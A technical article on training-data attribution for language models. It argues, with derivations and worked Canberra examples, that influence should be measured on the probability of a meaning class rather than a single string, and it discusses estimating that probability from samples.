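# Training-data attribution for the probability that a language model expresses a given meaning

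## Training-data attribution and the choice of what to measure

Training-data attribution is the attempt to work out which training examples made a machine-learning model behave as it does, by estimating how its behaviour would differ if the developers had left out particular examples or given them more weight. Researchers use it to debug unwanted outputs, to choose training data and to trace a model's factual claims to documents that support them.

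Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". Which training documents led it to that answer? A large corpus contains many candidates, including encyclopedia entries, news from the Australian parliament, travel guides, and pages that never mention Australia but show that a question about a capital is answered with the name of a city. Pages that wrongly call Sydney the capital will have made "Canberra" less likely.

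In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) divide an attribution question into three choices: the behaviour to attribute, the units of training data to credit, and the measure of influence that connects them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that algorithm designers have mostly worked on making the influence measure faster and more scalable. The choice of behaviour gets less attention. Yet every method needs a single number to represent a behaviour such as "the model answers that Canberra is the capital", and more than one number could do so.

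### The leave-one-out effect

The plainest definition of a document's effect comes from removing it. Train one model on the whole corpus, train another on the corpus minus that document, and compare. The difference is the document's leave-one-out effect. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use the term measurement function for the rule that makes the comparison possible: a function $\phi$ that takes a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and returns a single number. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters after training on everything and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training without example $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

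$$\phi(\hat\theta) - \phi(\hat\theta_{-z}).$$

A positive value means that $z$ raises the measurement. Many papers measure a loss, where lower is better, or subtract in the opposite order, so interpreting a sign requires knowing the paper's convention.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large language model, because it would take one full retraining per training example. Retraining is also random. The starting parameters and data order vary between runs, so two models trained on the same corpus will give different values of $\phi$. Ilyas and Engstrom hold this randomness fixed and study one particular model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) instead treats the effect of a change in the data as a shift in the distribution of outputs over training runs.

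Leave-one-out also misses group effects, as the Canberra example shows. If ten thousand pages state the fact, the model will probably still produce it after any one of them is removed from the training data, and each page's leave-one-out effect will be close to zero even though the pages jointly account for the answer. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the theoretical objections to leave-one-out as a target.

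### The influence-function formula

Influence functions replace retraining with calculus. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The trick is to change an example's weight by a tiny amount instead of deleting it. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the training loss on example $z$, which for a language model is the negative log-probability of the text. Training on $n$ examples minimises the average loss. Now add a little extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$, so that training minimises

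$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i;\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

At the minimum the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how the minimum moves: $d\hat\theta/d\epsilon = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$. Deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the chain rule carries the shift in the parameters through to the measurement:

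$$\phi(\hat\theta) - \phi(\hat\theta_{-z}) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand side, usually without the constant $1/n$, is the influence score of $z$.

The rightmost factor is the training-example gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$, which, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the parameters. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in every direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push along directions where moving the parameters would raise the loss a lot, and stretches it along directions where moving them would raise the loss only a little. The measurement gradient $\nabla\phi$ is the direction in which the measurement rises fastest. A document gets a high score when its push, after this correction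 for curvature, has a large inner product with $\nabla\phi$.

Only $\nabla\phi$ depends on the behaviour under study. The Hessian and the training gradients are the same whether that behaviour is an answer about Canberra or the model's politeness. Measuring the probability of a meaning instead of a string therefore changes only $\nabla\phi$ in the formula. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) defines influence for any differentiable function of the parameters and applies it to a model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences.

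The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model trained to its minimum. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and their Hessian may have no inverse. Practitioners therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is better behaved, and add a small multiple of the identity to it, a step known as damping. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give the full argument in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. These changes affect what the score means. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* interprets it as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a prediction of retraining without the sentence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic, since they derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming convexity.

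### Approximations, and a test by retraining

For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries. The main methods differ in how they get around it.

- Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and scores a document by how well its gradient lines up with the measurement gradient.
- EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates the layer's curvature by a product of two much smaller matrices, with a correction to the eigenvalues; Anthropic's *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* (2023) used it on models of up to 52 billion parameters.
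- TrackStar compresses all gradients and estimates curvature from the correlations among the compressed gradients.
- MAGIC, an example of unrolled differentiation, works backwards through every step of the training run and obtains the exact derivative of the measurement with respect to each example's weight.

The usual check on such methods is the linear datamodeling score. An experimenter draws many random subsets of the training data, retrains the model on each and records the measurement. The attribution method predicts each measurement by adding up the influence scores of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the recorded measurements. It is 1 if the predictions rank the retrained models perfectly and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

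*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, reports this test on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.983, EK-FAC 0.257, TrackStar 0.184, and SOURCE, which approximates unrolled differentiation by dividing the training run into a few segments, 0.387. The lower-scoring methods are still useful because MAGIC needs control of the training run, which rules it out for the pretraining of a model whose developer has released only the final parameters. Part of the gap also comes from crude handling of the Hessian. Wang and colleagues computed the inverse-Hessian step more accurately and reached about 0.5 in many settings, or 0.6 after averaging over several trained models.

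Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores identify the training sentences that teach a model a property, using facts much like the Canberra one, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They first found the sentences that carried the property and confirmed by retraining that the model learned it from them. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the target property.

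A linear datamodeling score measures how well an attribution method predicts a chosen measurement function $\phi$, so a method can score almost perfectly even when $\phi$ is a poor proxy for the behaviour of interest.

### Why the usual measurement is one string

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole completion $y = y_1 \dots y_k$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

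$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The usual measurement function in language-model attribution is this log-probability for one particular completion, or its negative, the loss. We call this the fixed-string measurement. Deng and colleagues list negative log-likelihood as a common target for standard language models, and recent papers still use it. For example, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) traces generated outputs back to training data using the average negative log-probability per token.

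The fixed-string measurement is attractive because it is the quantity that training minimised, existing software differentiates it exactly in one pass, and nobody has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

However, a completion's log-probability depends on the phrasing as well as the fact. For example, if a model gives the four words of "The capital is Canberra" probabilities of 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.95 (invented numbers, ignoring the token that ends the answer), their product is about 0.11 and its logarithm about −2.17. "Canberra" contributes only −0.05 of that. Nearly all the possible improvement would come from making the model more likely to open with "The" and continue with "is". The gradient also gives more weight to these words. Yu and colleagues show that the gradient of a token's log-probability equals $(1-p)$ times the gradient of its log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, so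 a token the model already predicts with confidence adds almost nothing to the completion's gradient. Here the factor $(1-p)$ is 0.70 for "The" and 0.05 for "Canberra".

Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on fictitious facts, so that they knew which documents were responsible for each fact. Switching from log-probability to log-odds moved one correct document from rank 582 out of 1,000 to first. This is only indirect evidence about which measurement to use, because their queries had one-token answers. For a single token, the switch multiplies the measurement gradient by a constant, which cannot change a ranking. The gain must have come from the gradients of the training documents, which contain both tokens the model predicts confidently and tokens it does not.

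### Surface form competition

The problem with scoring single strings first drew attention in multiple-choice testing. In 2021 the standard way to give such a test to GPT-2 or GPT-3 was to compute the probability of each listed option and choose the highest. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different wordings of one concept share its probability. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A." Another question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option, "whirlpool bath", loses probability to "bathtub", which is also a good answer but is not on the list.

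Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, turned this into a quantity. Let a meaning class $C$ be the set of all completions to a prompt that count as saying the same thing, and let the class probability be their total:

$$p_\theta(C \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

For one answer option, the competition is the class probability minus the probability of the listed wording. For a whole question, it is the sum of these differences over the options. Listing all of $C$ is rarely practical, but the total competition cannot exceed the probability that the model assigns outside the listed options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45 and the prediction would not change. Wiegreffe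 and colleagues found that when instruction-tuned models were shown the options and two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of predictions.

So a good prompt can largely remove the problem from multiple-choice tests that display their options, but it remains in tests that score each answer text separately. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and by more in some tests, just by rewording the correct answer. Models of 70 and 120 billion parameters were similarly sensitive. Some of that rise is automatic, because they kept the best-scoring of several wordings for the right answer but used only one wording for each wrong answer. Their controlled comparison is more convincing. They trained models on the same corpus in different wordings, and standard scoring produced gaps of more than 2 points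 between models with the same knowledge. Scoring every option by its best paraphrase cut the gaps to below 1 point.

Training-data attribution has the same problem, and usually without a list of answer options. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives the bare answer "Canberra" a probability of 0.50 and all other correct wordings a total of 0.41. Training on a page of one-word quiz answers, none about Australia, moves 0.10 from the longer wordings to the bare one. The log-probability of "Canberra" rises from −0.69 to −0.51, so a fixed-string measurement would count the page as helping the model name the capital. But the class probability, which is the total for all correct wordings, stays at 0.91.

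Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, also argue that single test examples bias attribution towards lexical and syntactic resemblance. They propose instead measuring how strongly the model's internal activations point in a direction associated with a concept, such as sycophancy. This avoids having to choose a string, but it leaves open whether the model will express the concept in its output, which is what the Canberra question is about.

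### What researchers have built so far

The parts of an attribution method for class probability exist separately. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups sampled answers by meaning and adds up the probabilities in each group to measure a model's uncertainty. Bergson takes sampled answers scored by a language-model judge and derives a measurement gradient from them.

The method most similar to the complete method is a training algorithm from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It samples a group of answers to a question, clusters them by meaning, and rewards each answer with the fraction of the group that shares its meaning. Training on that reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, so gradients built from sampled class frequencies are informative, at least when pooled over about 20,000 prompts.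 For the mathematical tasks, however, the algorithm used pattern-matching rules to cluster the answers. Its reward also favours whichever meaning is already common, whereas attribution has to fix one meaning in advance and leave the model unchanged.

No study appears to have carried out the whole procedure. Such a study would define a meaning class by entailment, so that two answers belong together if each can be inferred from the other. It would then estimate the gradient of the class's probability and use that gradient in the influence formula to score training documents.

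## Theory: what changes when a meaning replaces a string

For the prompt $x$ = "What is the capital of Australia?", let $C$ be the meaning class of all answers that name Canberra, however they are worded. We write $p(s)$ for $p_\theta(s \mid x)$, the probability that the model answers with the string $s$. The class probability, $P = \sum_{s \in C} p(s)$, is the chance that a sampled answer names Canberra.

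### What has to stay fixed

A meaning class belongs to one prompt, because the same words can express different meanings in reply to different prompts. *Semantic Uncertainty* gives the example of "Paris", which entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers a question about France's capital, but not on its own, where it states nothing. Similarly, "Canberra" belongs to the meaning class for a question about Australia's capital, but would express something else in reply to "Where were you born?"

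Each string in the sum also has to be a complete answer, including the token that ends it. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that the probabilities of a list of strings total at most 1 if none of them is the beginning of another. Without end tokens, a class that contains both "Canberra" and "Canberra, of course" breaks this condition. The probability of "Canberra" then already includes every continuation, so the sum counts "Canberra, of course" twice.

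The probability of a meaning also depends on the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) remark in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that choosing a different temperature effectively means using a different language model. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.30, "It's Canberra" with 0.20 and "Sydney" with 0.50, so each city has a total probability of 0.50. Halving the temperature squares these numbers and rescales them to sum to 1. Canberra's total then drops to 0.34, because it is split between two wordings and squaring shrinks smaller probabilities proportionally more. Influence scores computed at one temperature may therefore be inaccurate for a chatbot that runs at another.

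The class must stay the same across models, and this is the easiest condition to violate. *Semantic Uncertainty* builds its classes from a fresh batch of samples for each question, which is fine for measuring how uncertain one model is. But attribution compares two models, one trained with a document and one without it. If the experimenter clusters each model's samples separately, a cluster from one model has no defined counterpart in the other. For example, the largest cluster might mean Canberra before retraining and Sydney afterwards.

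Even when both clusterings contain an obvious Canberra cluster, its boundary can move. Write $C'$ for the class found after retraining and $P'$ for probabilities under the retrained model. The measured change is

$$P'(C') - P(C) = \big[P'(C) - P(C)\big] + \big[P'(C') - P'(C)\big].$$

Only the first bracket is an effect of the training data; the second comes from changing which strings are in the class. If the second clustering puts "It's Canberra", which has probability 0.20, in a cluster of its own, the measured probability of the meaning falls by 0.20 even though the model has not changed.

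The remedy is to define the class $C$ by a reference answer. A string belongs to $C$ if, as a reply to this prompt, it means the same as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training models to give correct answers, likewise defines correctness as equivalence to a reference answer instead of an exact match. An equivalence judge that makes mistakes still defines a fixed class if it always gives the same verdict on the same string, but that class may differ slightly from the intended one.

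### The gradient of a class probability

Influence functions need the gradient of the measurement. The derivative of $\log u$ is $1/u$, so $\nabla p(s) = p(s)\,\nabla \log p(s)$. Summing over the class and dividing by $P$ gives

$$\nabla \log P = \frac{\nabla P}{P} = \sum_{s \in C} \frac{p(s)}{P}\,\nabla \log p(s) = \sum_{s \in C} w(s)\,\nabla \log p(s).$$

Here $w(s) = p(s)/P$ is the wording share of $s$, its fraction of the class's probability. The shares sum to 1, so the gradient of $\log P$ is an average of the ordinary fixed-string gradients, weighted by how often the model uses each wording when it expresses the meaning.

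Davis and Recht (2025) already derived this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, for the case where $C$ is the set of correct answers to a question. They write it as the average string gradient conditional on the answer being correct. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) found the same weights earlier, in *From Language to Programs*, when training a model to translate instructions into small computer programs, where many different programs produce the right result.

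The version in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also covers models that write out their reasoning before answering. For such a model, even the one-word answer "Canberra" is a class of outputs, because its probability is a sum over every chain of reasoning that ends in it. The formula still holds if $s$ stands for the whole output, including the reasoning, and only the final answer determines whether $s$ belongs to $C$. Measuring one recorded output as a fixed string would cover a tiny part of that class.

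### From gradients to influence scores

Write $I(z;\phi)$ for the influence score of document $z$ on a measurement $\phi$. The influence formula multiplies $\nabla\phi$ by quantities that do not depend on $\phi$, so a weighted average of gradients produces the same weighted average of scores:

$$I(z;\log P) = \sum_{s \in C} w(s)\, I(z;\log p(s)).$$

A document's influence on the meaning is thus the average of its influences on the individual wordings, weighted by their shares. This still holds if we replace the Hessian with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, as Wang and colleagues do. Their method runs hundreds of iterations to multiply each measurement gradient by the inverse matrix. If we average the wordings' gradients first, we do this only once for the meaning instead of once for every wording.

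Some implementations are not linear. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale every gradient to length 1 so that a few very large ones do not dominate the rankings. After rescaling, averaging the scores for several wordings no longer gives the score for the averaged gradient, so such a method has to average the gradients before rescaling.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives only four answers to the capital question: "Canberra" with probability 0.30, "It's Canberra" with 0.20, "Sydney" with 0.30 and "It's Sydney" with 0.20. The class probability of Canberra is 0.50, and the wording shares within that class are 0.6 and 0.4.

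Two documents influence this model's logits, the scores it turns into probabilities. Document A, perhaps an encyclopedia entry on Canberra, raises the logits of both Canberra strings by one unit. Document B, perhaps a page of casual conversation, raises the logits of both strings that begin with "It's".

Raising the logits of some strings lowers the probability of the others, because probabilities must sum to 1. If a document raises the logit of each string $s$ by $u(s)$, then to first order the log-probability of $s$ changes by $u(s)$ minus the average of $u$ over all the model's answers, weighted by their probabilities. For document A that average is $0.30 + 0.20 = 0.5$, so the log-probability of each Canberra string rises by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. For document B the average is 0.4, so the log-probability of "It's Canberra" rises by $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ and that of "Canberra" falls by 0.4.

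Document A has an effect of 0.5 on the class, since both wordings gain that much. Document B has an effect of $0.6 \times (-0.4) + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$. It moves probability from "Canberra" to "It's Canberra" and from "Sydney" to "It's Sydney", so the probability that the model says Canberra is the capital stays at 0.50.

| Measurement | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Canberra" | 0.5 | −0.4 |
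| Log-probability of "It's Canberra" | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Equal-weight average of the two | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Log class probability | 0.5 | 0 |

So a researcher who happens to choose "It's Canberra" as the target string will rank the casual conversation above the encyclopedia entry. Choosing "Canberra" gives the right order but makes the conversation look harmful. Both scores for document B correctly measure its effect on the probability of the chosen string.

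The numbers in the table are rates of change, which is what influence functions estimate. Applying the full one-unit shift gives somewhat different values. The log-probability of "It's Canberra" rises by 0.38 under document A and by 0.48 under document B, so the ranking is still reversed. The class probability under document B remains exactly 0.50, but the averaging formula is no longer exact for a shift of this size. The share-weighted average of the two log-probability changes under document B is −0.12, while $\log P$ has not changed. In an experiment that retrains the model, it is safer to sum the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

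### Separating the meaning from the wording

Since $w(s) = p(s)/P$, taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(s) = \log P + \log w(s),$$

and therefore

$$I(z;\log p(s)) = I(z;\log P) + I(z;\log w(s)).$$

A document's influence on a fixed string is the sum of its influence on the meaning and its influence on the choice of wording. For the string "It's Canberra", document A's score of 0.5 comes entirely from its influence on the meaning, while document B's score of 0.6 comes entirely from its influence on the wording.

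How large is the second term? Let $P_{\text{rest}}$ be the total probability of the other wordings in the class. The class gradient is a weighted average of the gradient for $s$ and the gradient for the rest, and subtracting it from the gradient for $s$ leaves

$$I(z;\log w(s)) = \big(1 - w(s)\big)\,\big[I(z;\log p(s)) - I(z;\log P_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

For document B and "It's Canberra" this is $0.6 \times [0.6 - (-0.4)] = 0.6$, as before.

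The term is zero if either factor is zero. The first factor is zero when the model has only one way of expressing the meaning. This is nearly true when a prompt demands a single letter or a single known word. If the dominant wording has a share of 0.95, only a twentieth of the gap in the bracket remains. The second factor is zero when the document raises or lowers the probabilities of all the wordings in the same proportion, as document A does. Neither condition is likely to hold for a long free-form answer. A particular paragraph has a tiny share of its class, so nearly all of the gap remains.

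There is evidence that the gap can be large. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) put the same questions into different answer formats, such as true-or-false, multiple choice and JSON. Gradients for different tasks in a shared format had a noise-corrected cosine similarity of about 0.4, while gradients for the same task in different kinds of format had a similarity of about zero. These figures do not apply directly to paraphrases, because the formats differ far more than "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" do and the comparison used no curvature correction. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) is closer to that case and reports that minor changes of wording or formatting can make attribution scores highly inconsistent when the content is the same.

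To illustrate near-zero similarity, suppose the gradients for "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" were at right angles and equally long. If the two strings' shares were 0.6 and 0.4, the class gradient would have a cosine of 0.83 with the gradient for "Canberra" but only 0.55 with the gradient for "It's Canberra".

The wording terms cancel on average over the model's own answers. Weighted by their shares, the gradients of $\log w(s)$ sum to the gradient of $\sum_s w(s)$, which is zero because the shares always add up to 1. So if a researcher picks the target string by sampling from the model's Canberra answers, the influence scores for that string are right in expectation. A single draw can still be far off. Document B would score −0.4 six times out of ten and 0.6 the other four, which averages to the correct score of zero. If someone else wrote the reference answer, the scores aren't guaranteed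 to be right even in expectation, because the wording may not be typical of the model.

### Why not average a list of paraphrases?

A simpler idea is to write several paraphrases of the answer, compute the influence on each and take the unweighted average. Existing software already supports this. Kowal and colleagues give the sum of the losses on a fixed test set as an example of a measurement function, and the test set could consist of $k$ paraphrases of one answer.

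In the Canberra example the plain average gives document B a score of 0.1, although B does not affect how often the model names Canberra. The reason is visible in what the average measures. If the list contains the whole class,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s \in C} \log p(s) = \log P - \log k - D(u \,\|\, w),$$

where $D(u \,\|\, w)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the actual wording shares $w$ are from equal shares $u$. A document can therefore raise the average without raising $P$, by making the model use the different wordings more evenly. Document B does this when it shifts the shares from 0.6 and 0.4 towards equality.

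Rare paraphrases make this problem worse. Suppose the list also includes "The Australian capital is the city of Canberra", which has a probability of 0.0001 under the model. A document that doubles this probability raises its logarithm by 0.69 and the average log-probability of the three wordings by 0.23, but it raises the class probability by only 0.0001. A hand-picked list also omits wordings that nobody thought of, and a document might make the listed wordings more likely and the missing ones less likely.

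Guu and colleagues nevertheless argue for equal or nearly equal weights in training. Their weights are proportional to $w(s)^\beta$, where $\beta = 1$ gives the wording shares and $\beta = 0$ weights all members of the class equally. They were worried about programs that reach the right result but are based on a wrong interpretation of the instruction. A typical instruction in their data had at least 1,600 programs that reached the right result, almost all of them of this kind. If such a program starts out 100 times as probable as the correct one, weighting by share gives it about 99% of the gradient. The experimental results were mixed. On sequences of five instructions, equal weights raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4% in one domain but lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% in another and from 48.3% to 46.3% in a third.

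Their argument concerns how a model ought to change. Attribution describes the model as it is, so the model's own shares are the correct weights. The bad programs do illustrate a risk of share weighting, though. If the definition of the class admits answers that do not express the intended meaning, and the model favours those answers, they will dominate the gradient.

### Probability, log-probability or log-odds

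The derivations above use $\log P$, but $P$ itself would also serve as a measurement, and so would the log-odds, $\log[P/(1-P)]$. Davis and Recht treat all of these as increasing functions of the same probability. The chain rule gives the gradients:

$$\nabla \log P = \frac{1}{P}\,\nabla P, \qquad \nabla \log\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{P(1-P)}\,\nabla P.$$

For one prompt and one trained model, $P$ is a fixed number, so the three gradients differ only in length. The three measurements therefore rank all documents in the same order and give each document the same sign.

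The usual evaluation cannot separate them either. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, who introduced the linear datamodeling score, compute it for each test example separately and then average. It is a rank correlation, and switching from $P$ to $\log P$ does not alter the order of the retrained models. (Averaging several retrained models before ranking them, as Park and colleagues do, can introduce small differences.)

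The choice starts to matter when a researcher pools prompts, for example to find the documents that most improve a model's knowledge of capitals. Each prompt then contributes $\nabla P$ multiplied by a weight, which is 1 for the probability, $1/P$ for its logarithm and $1/[P(1-P)]$ for the log-odds. *RL2ML* (2026) states the first two weights for reinforcement learning. Here is an invented pool of three questions and three documents, where each document affects only one question.

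| Document | Class probability of its question | Effect on $P$ | Effect on $\log P$ | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| F | 0.95 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.25 |

Document E comes first by probability, D by log-probability and F by log-odds.

These rankings answer different questions. Summed over the pool, $P$ is the expected number of questions that the model answers with the intended meaning, so E is the document that contributes most to that count. $\log P$ registers proportional changes and favours documents that help with things the model rarely expresses. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to interpret it. Let pass@$k$ be the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Then

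$$\nabla \log P = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k,$$

and $\nabla P$ is just the first term. Attribution of $\log P$ thus also gives credit for making an answer turn up occasionally in many attempts.

Log-odds treats a meaning and its absence symmetrically. If a document raises the log-odds of naming Canberra by some amount, it lowers the log-odds of not naming it by the same amount. Park and colleagues chose log-odds because a classifier's training loss is a simple logistic function of the log-odds of the correct label. This allows them to approximate a neural network by a logistic regression, for which good attribution formulas already exist. Their reason concerns the accuracy of the approximation and doesn't settle how much each prompt should count.

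The weighting can make a large practical difference in training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports a maze task on which a method that maximises $P$ did worse with 128 attempts per maze than a method that maximises an approximation to $\log P$ did with 4. Yu and colleagues found a large effect in attribution, when pooling the tokens of a training document. In one of their tests, with misleading look-alike documents in the training data, switching to log-odds raised the proportion of correct documents retrieved from 0.01 to 0.35. Also keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 1.00. Their result shows that a factor which is harmless for one item can determine the outcome when items are summed, though it does not show that log-odds is the best way to pool prompts.

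Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $P$. Part of their argument is that a sufficiently flexible model, trained to the optimum, would give correct answers with probability 1 under any of them. This reasoning does not apply to attribution, where the model is fixed and its class probabilities are usually well below 1. Plain $P$ is still a sensible default for pooling, because its units are easy to interpret and its weights stay finite. The weight $1/P$ is very large for a meaning that the model almost never expresses, which is also where sampling error in the estimate of $P$ matters most.

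### Contrasting two meanings

A document can raise the probability of an answer for reasons that have little to do with what the answer says. In a modified version of the example, the model names Canberra with probability 0.4, names Sydney with 0.4 and says "I don't know" with 0.2. A page of quiz answers that lowers the logit of "I don't know" by one unit raises the log class probabilities of Canberra and Sydney by 0.2 each, to first order. The model becomes more likely to name a city, but the relative probability of the two cities doesn't change.

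A contrast between classes removes such effects. The measurement is

$$\phi = \log P_{\text{Canberra}} - \log P_{\text{Sydney}},$$

and because influence is linear, a document's score is its influence on the first class minus its influence on the second. The quiz page scores 0. A document that raises the Canberra logits by one unit scores $0.6 - (-0.4) = 1$. What the contrast isolates is the choice between the two cities on those occasions when the model names one of them. If the model never gave any other answer, the contrast would equal the log-odds of Canberra.

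Sindlinger and colleagues apply the same subtraction to strings and call it the influence contrast. They test minimal pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself", and rank training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. Since the two sentences in a pair differ only in the property under study, the contrast should reflect that property more closely than either influence score alone.

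Minimal pairs can also cancel much of the wording term. In the model with four answers, one such pair is "It's Canberra" and "It's Sydney". Document B raises both by 0.6, so its contrast is 0, while document A's is $0.5 - (-0.5) = 1$. This matches the contrast between classes and needs neither samples nor an equivalence judge. The wordings must match, because comparing "It's Canberra" with plain "Sydney" gives document B a score of $0.6 - (-0.4) = 1$, which ties with document A.

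Even a well-matched pair works only if a document shifts the wording of both answers in the same way. For example, a tourism page with the slogan "It's Canberra" might raise the logit of that string by 1 and lower the logit of plain "Canberra" by two-thirds. To first order, the probability that the model names Canberra doesn't change, and neither do the probabilities of the two Sydney strings. The string contrast is then 1 even though the class contrast is 0.

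A contrast also depends on the choice of rival. Comparing Canberra with Melbourne would highlight different documents than comparing it with Sydney, and a document can score well just by making the rival less likely. In the example with "I don't know", a page that lowers the Sydney logits by one unit has a contrast of 1, the same as a page that raises the Canberra logits by one unit. But the first page raises the log class probability of Canberra by 0.4, and the second raises it by 0.6. The contrast is useful for studying why the model prefers Canberra to Sydney, but the class probability is a better measure for studying why it says Canberra at all.

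## Estimating the class probability and its gradient from samples

Nobody can list every way of saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so for a real model we have to estimate the class probability $P$ and its gradient from a sample of the model's answers. Suppose we draw $n$ answers to the prompt, and the equivalence judge puts $k$ of them in the class. We call these hits. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes.

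### Counting hits or adding up probabilities

The simplest estimate of $P$ is $k/n$, where $k$ of the $n$ sampled answers express the meaning. It is right on average for answers of any length, and its standard error is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/n}$. For $P = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.16 with 10 samples and 0.05 with 100. Counting needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when a provider hides the model's probabilities.

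A researcher who can see the probabilities has another option, which is to collect the distinct strings among the hits and add up their exact probabilities. The sum can never exceed $P$, because it covers only part of the class. It falls short by the probability of the wordings that never turned up, which on average is

$$\sum_{s \in C} p(s)\,\big(1-p(s)\big)^n,$$

since $(1-p(s))^n$ is the chance that all $n$ draws miss the string $s$. Take the four-answer model from the worked example, where "Canberra" has a probability of 0.30 and "It's Canberra" 0.20. With 20 samples the sum falls short of 0.50 by less than 0.003 on average, while the count has a standard error of 0.11. For short answers, adding up probabilities is much more accurate.

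Summing the probabilities of the distinct hits fails for long answers. Suppose a model expresses a meaning in a million different paragraphs, each with a probability of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so that $P$ is again 0.5. A hundred samples would contain about 50 hits, almost certainly all different, with a total probability of 0.000025. This is a valid lower bound on $P$, but it is too low to be useful. The fraction of samples that are hits would still be near 0.5.

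One repair is to divide by the total probability of all the strings found, inside and outside the class. This works for a handful of short answers, provided that each string enters the sum once. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the usual formula for semantic entropy when probabilities are available. With long answers, however, it does not estimate the class probability. Sampling already favours probable strings, and weighting each sampled string by its probability favours them again, so each string counts in proportion to $p(s)^2$. This has the same effect as halving the temperature, which can change the relative probabilities of the meanings.

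The count and the sum can also be combined. A researcher can list the most common wordings before sampling, add up their exact probabilities, and use the samples only to count hits that are not on the list. If the list covers 0.45 of a class probability of 0.50, sampling only needs to estimate the remaining 0.05. With 100 samples, this reduces the standard error from 0.05 to about 0.02.

### Meanings that never turn up

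Research on semantic entropy has closely studied how many meanings a small sample misses, because it usually relies on about 10 samples per question. McCabe and colleagues call the number of distinct meanings a model can express in reply to a prompt the semantic alphabet size. If the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on, then 10 samples miss an average of at least one meaning when there are five or more.

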